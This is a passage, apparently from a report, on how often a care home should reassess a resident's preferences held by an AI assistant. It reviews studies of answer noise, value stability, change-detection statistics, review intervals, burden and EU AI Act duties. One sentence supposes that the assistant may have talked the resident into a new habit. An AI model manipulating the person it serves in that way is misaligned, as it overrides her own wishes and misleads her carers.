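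The researchers put 25 of the 44 down to non-attitudes, which are answers people give when asked even though they have no opinion. For example, one rater scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were put down to constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four looked like failures to read the question, and only one looked like a real attitude that had not yet settled. The researchers judged the causes from the content, without asking the raters, and started from scores that were already inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common each kind is in general.

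Mrs Pryce could easily give answers of each kind. She probably has no view on whether the assistant should say "goodnight" or "sleep well". She does care whether it tells the nurse when she cries, but her answer may depend on whether she is thinking about being comforted or being left in peace.

Answers also depend on how and when staff ask. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of experiments in which hunger, question order and wording changed what people said they wanted. In the best-known example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If a carer rewords a question between assessments, or asks it before lunch one time and after lunch the next, Mrs Pryce's answers may differ even if her values haven't changed.

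Keeping the wording constant can leave a misunderstanding undetected, however. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss people who misread a question the same way every time. If Mrs Pryce always takes "privacy" to mean a closed door, and staff take it to mean her records, her answers will be steady but the entry will still be wrong.

### The same choices over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much people's answers to a serious question vary. They showed online participants two fictional patients who needed a kidney and asked who should get the only one available. The descriptions listed features such as the years of life each patient would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared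 in every session, with the order shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 people in one study and the 52 in another who answered at least 300 questions.

Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their most common answer. Someone who picks Patient A in eight showings out of ten has an instability of 20%. The figure cannot exceed 50%. A person who tossed a coin for each of ten showings would average about 38%, because whichever patient came up more often would count as their most common answer.

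Instability was about 1% or less on pairs where nearly all participants agreed. The researchers put it at about 10 to 18% on controversial pairs, though the four such pairs in their tables range from 10% to 14%. Instability also varied widely from person to person. On any one controversial pair, some participants always gave the same answer, and a few chose each option about half the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

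Carelessness explains little of this. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual one. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. A better explanation is that participants found these choices difficult because the two options were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and added up the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores, the more often the participant switched.

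Choices between nearly balanced options narrow down a person's weights the most, but the answers to them are also the most likely to be different next week. This is a problem for anyone who infers priorities from choices, as in the earlier calculation of how much weight Mrs Pryce gives to independence when she decides how to shower. Boerstler and colleagues add that some participants may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case their underlying view was stable even though their answers changed. Such indifference is harmless if the question is whether Mrs Pryce showers at eight or ten, because staff can record that she doesn't mind and stop asking.

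### Unstable answers and unstable models

Several of Boerstler's colleagues then ran a much larger version, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They described the patients by eight features and asked for 60 choices a session in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the two easy pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

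Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair and was higher on pairs with more trade-offs. It was also higher among people who considered more features and those who took longer to answer.

The repeated pairs show whether someone's answers change, but not whether the person has started weighing things differently. To look for that, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices from each session. They ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often both picked the same one. Two models will sometimes agree by luck, so the measure of model stability corrects for chance:

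model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Across all participants, stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

Low model stability does not prove that a person has changed, because a model fitted to 60 choices is only approximate. Boerstler and colleagues measured the effect of this by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule. In the larger study, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed only 89% of the time. For real people the figure was 80%, and for two different people it was 73%. Real participants were therefore less consistent than a fixed rule, but more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person would have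 arisen even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then relied increasingly on the most important one |
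| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, and changed their relative weights considerably |

A split at the median puts about half the participants on the "unstable" side however stable people are, so the group sizes don't show what proportion of people change. The groups are more useful for showing whom an AI system will serve badly. The researchers trained three kinds of model to predict participants' choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The 16-point gap came from models trained on one person each, and the 5-point gap came from one language model trained on everyone's answers, which did worse for all four groups.

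Errors also grew with time since training, most clearly in the least stable group. For these people, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training when the model had learned from their first, third or fourth session, and the rise narrowly missed significance for the second. Error grew slowly, by under two percentage points for each doubling of the number of questions. Steady random noise would make a model equally wrong the next day and the next week, so the rise suggests that something in these participants was changing, whether their priorities or just their willingness to concentrate.

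Of the 1,410 people who took part in the study, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. The results describe the 404, who may be more conscientious than those who left, or more in need of the money. Five sessions took a little over eight days on average, which is too short to show how far values move in a year. The participants were laypeople who decided about invented patients and had nothing at stake.

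Mrs Pryce's answers could be steadier because the questions are about her own life, but pain, poor sleep and new medicines could make them less steady. A reasonable first guess is that a resident's answers to difficult questions vary by 6 to 20%, until staff have enough of her own answers to estimate this directly.

### A test for one person

With an estimate of the noise, staff can work out how many changed answers should make them suspect a real change. Suppose Mrs Pryce has answered ten questions often enough for staff to know her usual answer to each, and that 15% of her answers depart from it by chance. Staff now ask all ten again. If the departures are independent of one another, the probability of exactly k departures is

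P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. She will give at least one unusual answer about 80% of the time, so one or two differences mean very little. Four or more happen by chance about 5% of the time. Staff could therefore take four as the signal to look further.

Now suppose her values have changed enough that each answer has an even chance of differing from her old usual one. Four or more answers will differ about 83% of the time, so the test will miss about one such change in six. The test is much weaker against smaller changes, catching only 44% of them if each answer has a one in three chance of differing.

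Staff often won't know her usual answers, because somebody asked each question only once before. The old answer may then have been the unusual one. Two answers disagree by chance if either of them departs from the usual answer and the other doesn't, so with a noise rate of p the chance of disagreement is

2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255

or about 25%. With ten questions, five or more disagreements now occur by chance about 8% of the time, so staff who want to keep false alarms at 5% or below must wait for six. They will then catch the same large change only about 38% of the time. Asking each question three times at the start, and taking the majority answer as the usual one, gives a result in between.

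| What staff compare the new answers with | Chance of disagreement per question | Changed answers needed | False alarms per 1,000 unchanged people | Large changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her known usual answers | 15% | 4 of 10 | 50 | 83% |
| The majority of three earlier answers | 19% | 5 of 10 | 28 | 62% |
| One earlier answer | 25% | 6 of 10 | 22 | 38% |

The formula 2p(1 − p) also helps compare studies that count different things. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two AI-written replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same reply in 68% of the pairs. The remaining 32% corresponds to a noise rate of about 20%. They repeated 74% of the first choices they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few judgements, this difference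 could be chance, but it fits the finding about close calls, and recording how strongly somebody prefers an option takes almost no effort.

If an assistant had 1,000 users and none of their values had changed, the four-in-ten test would still raise about 50 false alarms each round. If 50 users' values had changed, the test would flag about 41 of them, along with 47 or 48 people whose values had not. More than half the alarms would then be false, so an alarm is enough reason to talk to the person, but not to rewrite their record. In the care home, which has forty residents, staff should expect about two false alarms a round.

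The true number of false alarms could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that every answer is independent and has the same noise rate. Both kidney studies found large differences between people. Suppose two-thirds of users have a noise rate of 5% and the rest have a rate of 35%, which still averages 15%. Almost nobody in the first group will set off a false alarm, but nearly half of the second group will, and the total rises from 50 in 1,000 to about 160. The same arithmetic applies to one person who sleeps badly one night in three. On the morning after a bad night, all ten of her answers are unreliable, and she may well give four unusual ones even though her values haven't changed.

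Staff can reduce false alarms by repeating the ten questions on another day with everyone who set off an alarm, and acting only if the alarm recurs. The expected false alarms then fall from 50 to two or three in 1,000, but the proportion of large changes caught also falls, from 83% to 69%. This works only if whatever disturbed the first set of answers has passed by the second.

Staff can also choose questions to which a person's answers hardly ever vary. If the noise rate is 1%, as it was for the uncontroversial kidney pairs, two changed answers out of ten happen by chance less than once in 200 rounds. But such questions can miss smaller changes, because it takes a large change of priorities to reverse an answer that was never close. A sensible set would mix the two kinds and give more weight to changes in the steadier answers. If Mrs Pryce wavers about whether the assistant should remind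 her to drink, that is weak evidence that her values have changed. If she has always wanted her door shut at night and now asks twice for it to stay open, a carer should find out why.

### Which changes should count

Statistics can show that Mrs Pryce's answers have shifted by more than her usual noise, but not whether the assistant should follow the new answers. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should adapt to legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection or from adopting new values, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by fatigue, lapses of attention or the time of day.

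In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tried to find out how many short-term changes in moral judgments come from reasons. They gave people six stories and asked, for each one, whether somebody should sacrifice one person to save five. They repeated the questions twice, about a week apart. Between the first two rounds, 14% of the 288 participants' ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other, which gives a noise rate of about 8% by the formula above.

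People who had changed a judgement between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to change it again by the third. If reasons had produced these changes, most should have lasted. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one story after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the changed judgements. People may forget that they thought something over, and a story about a runaway trolley gives them little reason to reflect. Still, the results suggest treating an unexplained change over a week or two as noise until there is evidence otherwise.

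How long a change lasts is a useful sign of whether it is legitimate, but it isn't proof. A new sedative could make Mrs Pryce more compliant for as long as she takes it, so her answers would change and stay changed without any reflection on her part. She might also decide after careful thought to tell Helen about a biopsy, then decide against it a week later when the result came back clear. Both decisions would be legitimate, though the first lasted only days.

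Choices alone cannot show whether someone's values have changed. If Mrs Pryce starts ringing for a carer whenever she gets up at night, she may have seen her neighbour break a hip and decided that getting up alone wasn't worth the risk. Or she may be groggy from a new tablet, or lonely, or the assistant may have talked her into it. Keswani and colleagues met this problem in their data. Participants in two groups relied increasingly on a single feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a short cut, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or practice may have shown them what they cared about, which would favour the later answers. The researchers could not necessarily tell which was true even from months of further choices, so they call for data on people's reasons.

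A carer can ask people to explain their answers, but the explanations are less reliable than they sound. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI-written answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the page that asked for the explanation presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants didn't notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. One participant had preferred an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

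People presumably know their own wishes about their daughter better than they know two paragraphs about Lucifer. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the answers were about their own moral and political attitudes. Staff should still be careful about reading a record back for confirmation. If a carer says "You told us Helen should know everything, is that still right?", Mrs Pryce may agree and even supply a reason, whether or not the record was ever accurate. It is better to ask an open question first, write down her answer, and then show her the older answer in her own words with its date. If the two conflict, the carer can ask which she stands by, or whether it depends on something the record leaves out.

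The carer can also check facts that don't depend on Mrs Pryce's account of herself, such as whether she has started a new medicine, slept badly, had bad news or seen a neighbour fall. If her explanation fits an event in the records, and she gives the same answer on another day when she is rested, staff have good reason to believe she has changed her mind. If she can't explain the new answer, staff should not dismiss it for that reason alone, because many settled wishes come without an explanation.

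### When asking changes the answer

People who run these exercises report that the questions can change people's values as well as reveal them, which the test so far has not taken into account. Delgado and colleagues interviewed twelve researchers and practitioners, one of whom had built a system for allocating resources. This interviewee said that many of the people consulted had very different priorities by the end of the process. Someone might begin by wanting resources close to home, then, after comparing a series of options, wonder whether they should also consider poverty and income, since other people might care about those. The interviewee compared the work to "trying to hit a moving target".

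This is one person's recollection, but experiments have found similar effects. Kanwal and Tran describe a long line of research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and to value the rejected option less. The effect is most common when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as it often is in a close call. Wu cites studies in which the experimenters' swaps had lasting effects. People who had unwittingly defended the opposite of their political view later shifted how they intended to vote.

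Not all of these effects should count. The people who began to think about poverty had learned something about the decision, and most would probably say that their later answers were better. But someone who merely talked herself into an answer because a carer asked for a reason has learned nothing. In both cases the first answer is a poor baseline, because a later answer may differ as a result of the asking rather than anything that happened in the months between.

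A care home can reduce the problem by treating the first conversation as practice. Mrs Pryce has never lived with an assistant, so on her first afternoon she is guessing what it would be like to have one report to her daughter Helen. If staff ask again after two or three weeks, when she has seen what it tells Helen, and once more a few days later, they will have a better baseline and some idea of how much her answers vary.

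They should be cautious if Mrs Pryce's answers then become steadier with each round, because she may be working out what she wants or may just be repeating her usual answer. A carer can sometimes tell which by asking the question differently, such as by asking what Helen should have been told about last month's chest infection. If Mrs Pryce has only learned to repeat that Helen need only know about emergencies, she may well say that of course Helen should have been told.

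## Setting how often to reassess

Once staff have a baseline for Mrs Pryce and some idea of how much her answers vary, they still have to decide when to ask her again. The best interval depends on how fast people change, how much each check burdens them and how much harm an outdated record does. Researchers have measured only the first. Psychologists have followed people's broad values for years, and one recent study followed everyday preferences for thirteen weeks.

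### How fast basic values change

Studies that follow the same people over time usually report two figures. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores on a value at two dates. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 if the earlier order doesn't predict the later one. Mean change is how much the group's average score changes. Readers need both, because rank-order stability would still be 1 if everyone's score for security rose by the same amount.

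Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave one of Schwartz's questionnaires to 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. On average, participants came to care more about tradition, security, other people's welfare and power, and less about achievement. Teenagers' values change more. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports three-year stability between 0.30 and 0.56 for a longer list of narrower values. An assistant that helps teenagers with homework therefore needs more frequent checks than one used in a care home.

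Most studies of older adults also find slow change. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review of 25 adult samples, found small mean changes and moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years and found that values kept developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and found their value priorities highly stable, except for women's conservation values (security, tradition and conformity), whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

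*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) is the most useful study for a care home. It followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys in twelve years. The surveys used an older questionnaire, which the researchers matched to nine of Schwartz's values. Rank-order stability averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 between the first and the last.

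A figure of 0.53 looks like rapid change, but most of the shortfall must be noise. The gaps between surveys averaged two years. If real change had reduced the correlation to 0.53 in two years and continued at that pace, it would have reached 0.53⁶, or about 0.02, after twelve. To separate the two, suppose that noise multiplies every correlation by a constant q, and that a share s of the underlying correlation survives each year:

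0.533 = q × s²

0.441 = q × s¹²

Dividing the second line by the first gives s¹⁰ = 0.83, so s is about 0.98. On this rough estimate, the underlying correlation falls by 2% a year and is still about 0.8 after twelve years.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites correlations of 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years, which suggest faster change. But the 0.56 figure comes from studies of people going through transitions such as migration, and the amount of noise varies between studies.

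In the Dutch panel, mean ratings changed most in the youngest generation, whose rating of stimulation fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale over the twelve years. Leijen and colleagues found no mean change in the oldest generation, to which Mrs Pryce would belong. But rank-order stability in that generation was 0.40, compared with 0.47 among baby boomers. Some of the oldest participants may have changed in directions that cancelled out, or their answers may have been noisier.

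Smallenbroek and Stanciu point out that the earlier analysis kept only people who took part in every survey. Anyone who became seriously ill or moved into a care home probably dropped out. Their own analysis of the same panel includes 10,860 people but stops at age 70. These studies give good reason to expect basic values to change slowly, but none followed people in Mrs Pryce's situation.

### How fast everyday preferences change

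Most of what the assistant stores is more specific than a basic value, and may change faster. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants keep up with changing users, and includes data on real people. Over thirteen weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, giving 83,024 ratings in all. They rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or crowded places, on a seven-point scale. In each survey, they also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect and rated those. At the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six again.

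The researchers analysed 470 events that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of them (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. This share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 46% at two points and falling to 7% at four.

Some of the 17.5% may be noise. Li and colleagues don't report how often ratings move that far when nothing has happened. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of jumping three points for no reason, noise alone would produce a qualifying shift after 18% of events. Those shifts would involve about 2.2 ratings on average. The observed shifts involved 2.6, so they were more clustered than independent noise would be. Events that changed related preferences together would produce such clusters, but so would a few participants who answered carelessly.

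People whose plans fell through would make a natural comparison group, since they rated the same six preferences twice without experiencing the event. The researchers left delayed and cancelled events out of their estimate, but they released the data, so others could make this comparison. The same data could show whether the shifts lasted, because participants continued to rate preferences linked to earlier events in later surveys.

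The participants were also very unlike care-home residents. Almost all were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They had planned the events, which excludes most falls and bereavements. In the absence of closer data, the calculations below assume that Mrs Pryce has one relevant event every four weeks, and that 17.5% of these events change something the assistant needs to know. That gives 0.175 / 4 = 0.04375 changes a week, or about one every 23 weeks.

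### Working out an interval

Suppose staff check Mrs Pryce's record every T weeks. Let C be the cost of one check, which includes her time and effort and the risk in what she discloses. Let L be the harm a stale record does each week, in the same units. The checks cost C/T a week. A change can come at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 weeks on average. If changes arrive at rate r, then

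average weekly cost ≈ C/T + LrT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, which is at

T = √(2C / (rL))

If the burden of one check is the unit, then C = 1, and if two weeks of a stale record do harm equal to that burden, then L = 0.5. With r = 0.04375, the best interval is about 9.6 weeks.

This approximation overstates the harm over long intervals, because it counts a second change before the next check as extra harm even though the record is already stale. If a record is either stale or not, the exact formula is

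average weekly cost = C/T + L(1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT))

which is lowest at about 11 weeks. Staff don't need to get this exactly right. Checking twice as often raises the weekly cost by about a fifth, and checking half as often raises it by about a sixth.

The interval varies much more between kinds of entry. The table uses the exact formula and the same rate of change throughout.

| What staff check | C | L | Best interval | Weekly cost |
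|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she needs help at once when she gets up at night | 1 | 5 | 3 weeks | 0.65 |
| What Helen may hear about her health | 1 | 0.5 | 11 weeks | 0.19 |
| The same, in a conversation four times as demanding | 4 | 0.5 | 28 weeks | 0.35 |
| Which music she likes in the morning | 1 | 0.1 | 34 weeks | 0.08 |

An outdated rule about getting up at night could lead to a broken hip, so it is worth checking every few weeks. An outdated playlist is a small annoyance, which Mrs Pryce can fix by asking for something else. If L falls below about 0.044, the formula gives no scheduled checks, because a check keeps the record accurate for 23 weeks on average and the harm avoided in that time is too small to justify the check.

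The values of C and L are guesses, and they are most useful for comparing entries. Staff may not know whether L is 0.5 or 0.8 for what Helen hears, but they can probably agree that a mistake about falls is many times worse than a mistake about music. The rate r is based on data, though from very different people. If half the shifts that Li and colleagues counted were noise, the interval would be 15 weeks instead of 11. Counting shifts of two points would make it 8 weeks, and counting only shifts of four points would make it 17, if the harm per week stayed the same.

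The formula also assumes that a check always reveals a change. The ten-question test described earlier caught 83% of large changes when staff knew Mrs Pryce's usual answers, but only 38% when they had one earlier answer to each question. Suppose a check catches a share d of changes, and that a missed change has the same chance of being caught next time. A change then waits T/2 weeks for the first check and, on average, another (1 − d)/d intervals after that. The approximate best interval becomes

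T = √(C / (rL(1/d − 1/2)))

The 9.6-week interval shortens to 8.1 weeks when d is 83% and to 4.6 weeks when d is 38%. A home that saves time on the first few conversations therefore has to hold more conversations later.

Basic values need a different rate. A correlation that falls by 2% a year can't be converted directly into r, because it doesn't show how many people changed or when. If, once every ten years, one of Mrs Pryce's basic values changed in a way that mattered, the best interval with C = 1 and L = 0.5 would be about 47 weeks, so a yearly conversation about what matters to her would be close enough.

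### Asking after events instead

A fixed schedule is easy to plan and audit, but the timing of its checks doesn't depend on what has happened. If Mrs Pryce falls the day after a check, an eleven-week schedule leaves the old rule in place for nearly eleven weeks. The alternative is to check whenever certain events, called triggers, occur. The "review if" field in her record already lists some, such as a fall or a new sedative. Others are a new stakeholder (e.g. a son taking over from Helen), a complaint, and Mrs Pryce repeatedly overruling the assistant.

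Most triggers are false alarms. If 17.5% of events change something, staff who ask after every event make about six enquiries for each change they find. On the eleven-week schedule, they make only two or three, because there is a 39% chance that something has changed by the time of each check. The advantage of triggers is that staff find the change within days.

Whether speed is worth the extra questions depends on the harm. With one event every four weeks and C = 1, asking after each event creates a burden of 0.25 a week, much less than the 0.65 under the best fixed schedule for help at night. The fixed schedule's burden is slightly lower for what Helen may hear, at 0.19, and only 0.08 for music. The two approaches are equal when L is about 0.8. After most events, a carer should ask about anything that affects safety and leave questions of taste for the next scheduled conversation.

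Staff can improve on the six-to-one ratio by choosing which events are relevant to which entries. A fall is relevant to how Mrs Pryce gets up at night but probably not to what she wants to listen to. Li and colleagues let participants choose the preferences that an event might affect, so even the 17.5% figure depends on someone having matched events to preferences sensibly.

The carer should also ask Mrs Pryce what she wants now, rather than leave the assistant to infer it from the event, since the AI models tested on HorizonBench often kept using the old preference. Questions about safety can't wait, but others are better left for a week or two, until the pain and shock of something like a fall have passed.

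### Detecting a run of corrections

Some changes appear first in how a person treats the assistant. Mrs Pryce may start cutting it off when it offers help, or asking it to take back a message to Helen. One correction means little, but a sustained increase in corrections is worth investigating. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a method from industrial quality control for detecting such increases early.

Each week, the system counts her corrections, x, subtracts an allowance, k, and adds the result to a running total. The total never falls below zero:

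S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

When S reaches a threshold, h, the system alerts a member of staff. The allowance, k, should lie between the normal number of corrections and the number that would cause concern. Say Mrs Pryce normally makes two corrections a week and staff want to know if this rises to five. They set k at 3 and h at 5. If she then makes 2, 5, 4, 3 and 6 corrections in successive weeks, S goes 0, 2, 3, 3, 6. The alert comes in the fifth week because the excess has built up, although no single week would have been alarming by itself.

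The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. If her corrections are independent of one another and average two a week, these settings give a false alarm about once every 190 weeks. If the average jumps to five, the alarm comes after about three weeks. A rise from two to three takes about fifteen weeks to detect, longer than the eleven-week schedule. In a home with forty such residents, staff would get about eleven false alarms a year, which is manageable if an alarm leads only to a conversation. Corrections that come in bursts, as they might when she is ill, would cause more false alarms.

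A second running total can detect a fall in corrections by adding the allowance minus the count. This would have helped in the earlier example, where Mrs Pryce gradually stops saying no, because a system that relies only on corrections to detect trouble would treat her silence as satisfaction.

CUSUM requires no extra effort from residents, but somebody has to log their behaviour, which reduces their privacy. It also depends on people correcting the assistant. A resident who can't speak easily, or who has given up on being understood, may never trigger it.

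### What triggers miss

Many changes in values happen without an event or correction to signal them. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, found that people's values changed about as much when researchers recorded only the passing of time as they did after many kinds of event. The analysis covers four groups of Schwartz's values and measures change in standard deviations, the usual spread of scores between people. The average change was between 0.23 and 0.32 after a period of education, the most studied event, and between 0.28 and 0.46 over time alone. War and terrorism had a larger effect on conservation values, at 0.94, though this estimate rests on three samples.

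These averages are imprecise. Results varied so widely between studies that Pop and David thought a single overall figure was unjustified, and the estimates for time alone rest on only six to eight samples for each group of values. Every average is positive, even for groups of values that Schwartz's theory treats as opposed, which suggests that the analysis pooled the size of each change without its direction. If so, random fluctuation would raise all the figures. Still, the averages don't support the idea that values stay the same until a dramatic event.

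Nobody has measured what share of relevant changes leave no visible trace. If it is one in four, hidden changes in the care-home example would occur at a rate of about 0.011 a week. Staff who relied entirely on triggers would then have a 43% chance of missing at least one within a year, unless an enquiry about something else revealed it.

A slow fixed schedule catches these changes. Since triggers already deal with the other three-quarters, the schedule can use the lower rate, which means reassessing what Helen may hear about every 21 weeks and help at night about every six. If a home's triggers miss more changes, because night staff don't record falls or relatives don't mention bad news, the intervals should be closer to the original 11 and three weeks.

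Scheduled conversations can also show whether the triggers work. If staff keep finding changes that no trigger picked up, they should ask when each change happened and whether the home had any record that could have alerted them.

### Letting people start a review

A schedule and a list of triggers both reflect what the staff thought might change. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, argue that designers can't know in advance every consideration that will matter, even if they consult stakeholders. They use an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, without taking into account that the bomb is on the wagon too.

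The proposed remedy is contestability, which means that people can challenge what an AI system does and that the challenge can change the system. It is meant to last throughout the system's life, because misalignment tends to grow with time. Designers can learn from an objection about a consideration they had overlooked. The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how many faults objections would uncover.

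Mrs Pryce's neighbour might complain that he wakes whenever the assistant asks her, at two in the morning, whether she would like someone to come. Nothing in her record would have prompted a check, because her preferences haven't changed and the assistant is following its rule correctly. Staff would learn from the complaint that the rule also affects him, and they might turn down the volume at night or replace the spoken question with a light.

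For this to work, everyone on the stakeholder register needs a way to ask for a review, including people who never use the assistant. They should be able to ask a person, since someone who distrusts the assistant won't want to complain through it. The home should also name who will respond and by when, and record what changed. Kuilman and colleagues stress that contesting a system is useful only if it leads to meaningful adaptation. Residents whose complaints change nothing will probably stop making them.

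A person can be allowed to start a review without being allowed to decide its outcome. Helen may fairly ask staff to reconsider how little the assistant tells her, but the information is about her mother's health, so Mrs Pryce should still decide.

Complaints, like the documents that staff read for the first model, come mostly from people who can speak up or have someone to do it for them, so they don't replace scheduled checks. If every objection in a year came from relatives, that would be a reason for staff to spend more of their scheduled time with residents.

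### Review duties in law

Some organisations also have a legal duty to keep their assessments current. The main example in the EU's AI Act is the duty to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights. *Article 27*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out this duty. It applies when public bodies, or private organisations that provide public services, use any of most of the systems that the Act's Annex III classes as high-risk. It also applies to anyone who uses certain high-risk systems for purposes such as judging creditworthiness.

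Before first using the system, the organisation must describe how, for how long and how often it will use it, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it might do them. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. If it later considers that any of this information has changed or is out of date, it must take steps to update it. Article 27 sets no interval for these updates.

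The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date. It also gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, which Article 27 does not cover.

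An assistant that chats with residents and reminds them about meals may not be high-risk under Annex III. A home would need legal advice on this, particularly if the system also helped decide who receives care. Even where Article 27 applies, it concerns categories of people rather than individuals, so a home could comply while Mrs Pryce's record was two years out of date.

The wording also leaves a practical gap. The duty to update begins when the organisation "considers" that something has changed, so it never begins for an organisation that doesn't check. The care home could deal with this by rereading its impact assessment once a year, on the same day that staff review the stakeholder register and note who has arrived, who has left and who has never been asked.

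## Limiting the time and attention asked of people

The calculation of review intervals treated the resources needed for each check as fixed, but staff can reduce them. Much of what a check requires is people's time, attention and effort, together called burden. If each of the forty residents has a ten-minute conversation every six weeks, residents spend about 58 hours a year answering questions, and staff spend as long asking them. An assistant in every bedroom could ask far more often at almost no cost to the home, but residents would still have to answer, and people who are tired or bored give worse answers.

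### What repeated questioning does to people and their answers

Most of the evidence comes from experience sampling, a research method in which people answer short questionnaires on a phone several times a day. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to answer a 30-item or 60-item questionnaire three, six or nine times a day for 14 days.

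Students given the 60-item questionnaire rated the burden 0.62 points higher on a seven-point scale than those given the 30-item one. They also completed fewer questionnaires and reported paying slightly less attention. For a woman asked three times a day, the estimated completion rate was 84% with 60 items and 89% with 30. How often the phone beeped made no significant difference to burden or completion, and no consistent difference to reported attention.

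The researchers paid students more for answering more often, which may have hidden some of the burden. When asked what payment would be fair, students questioned nine times a day said €71 on average, while those questioned three times a day said €49. The two students who dropped out during the two weeks were both getting the long questionnaire nine times a day.

Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design* and reached the opposite conclusion about careless answers. They estimated carelessness from the time students spent on each screen. By this measure, more frequent questioning produced more careless answers and a steeper rise in them over the fortnight, while questionnaire length made no difference. The estimates had little relation to how attentive the students said they were or to whether they passed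 attention checks.

Neither self-reports nor response times are clearly the better measure of attention. People may not notice or admit that their attention has slipped, and someone who answers quickly may just be used to the questions. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 706 adults whose response times fell by 32% within a week.

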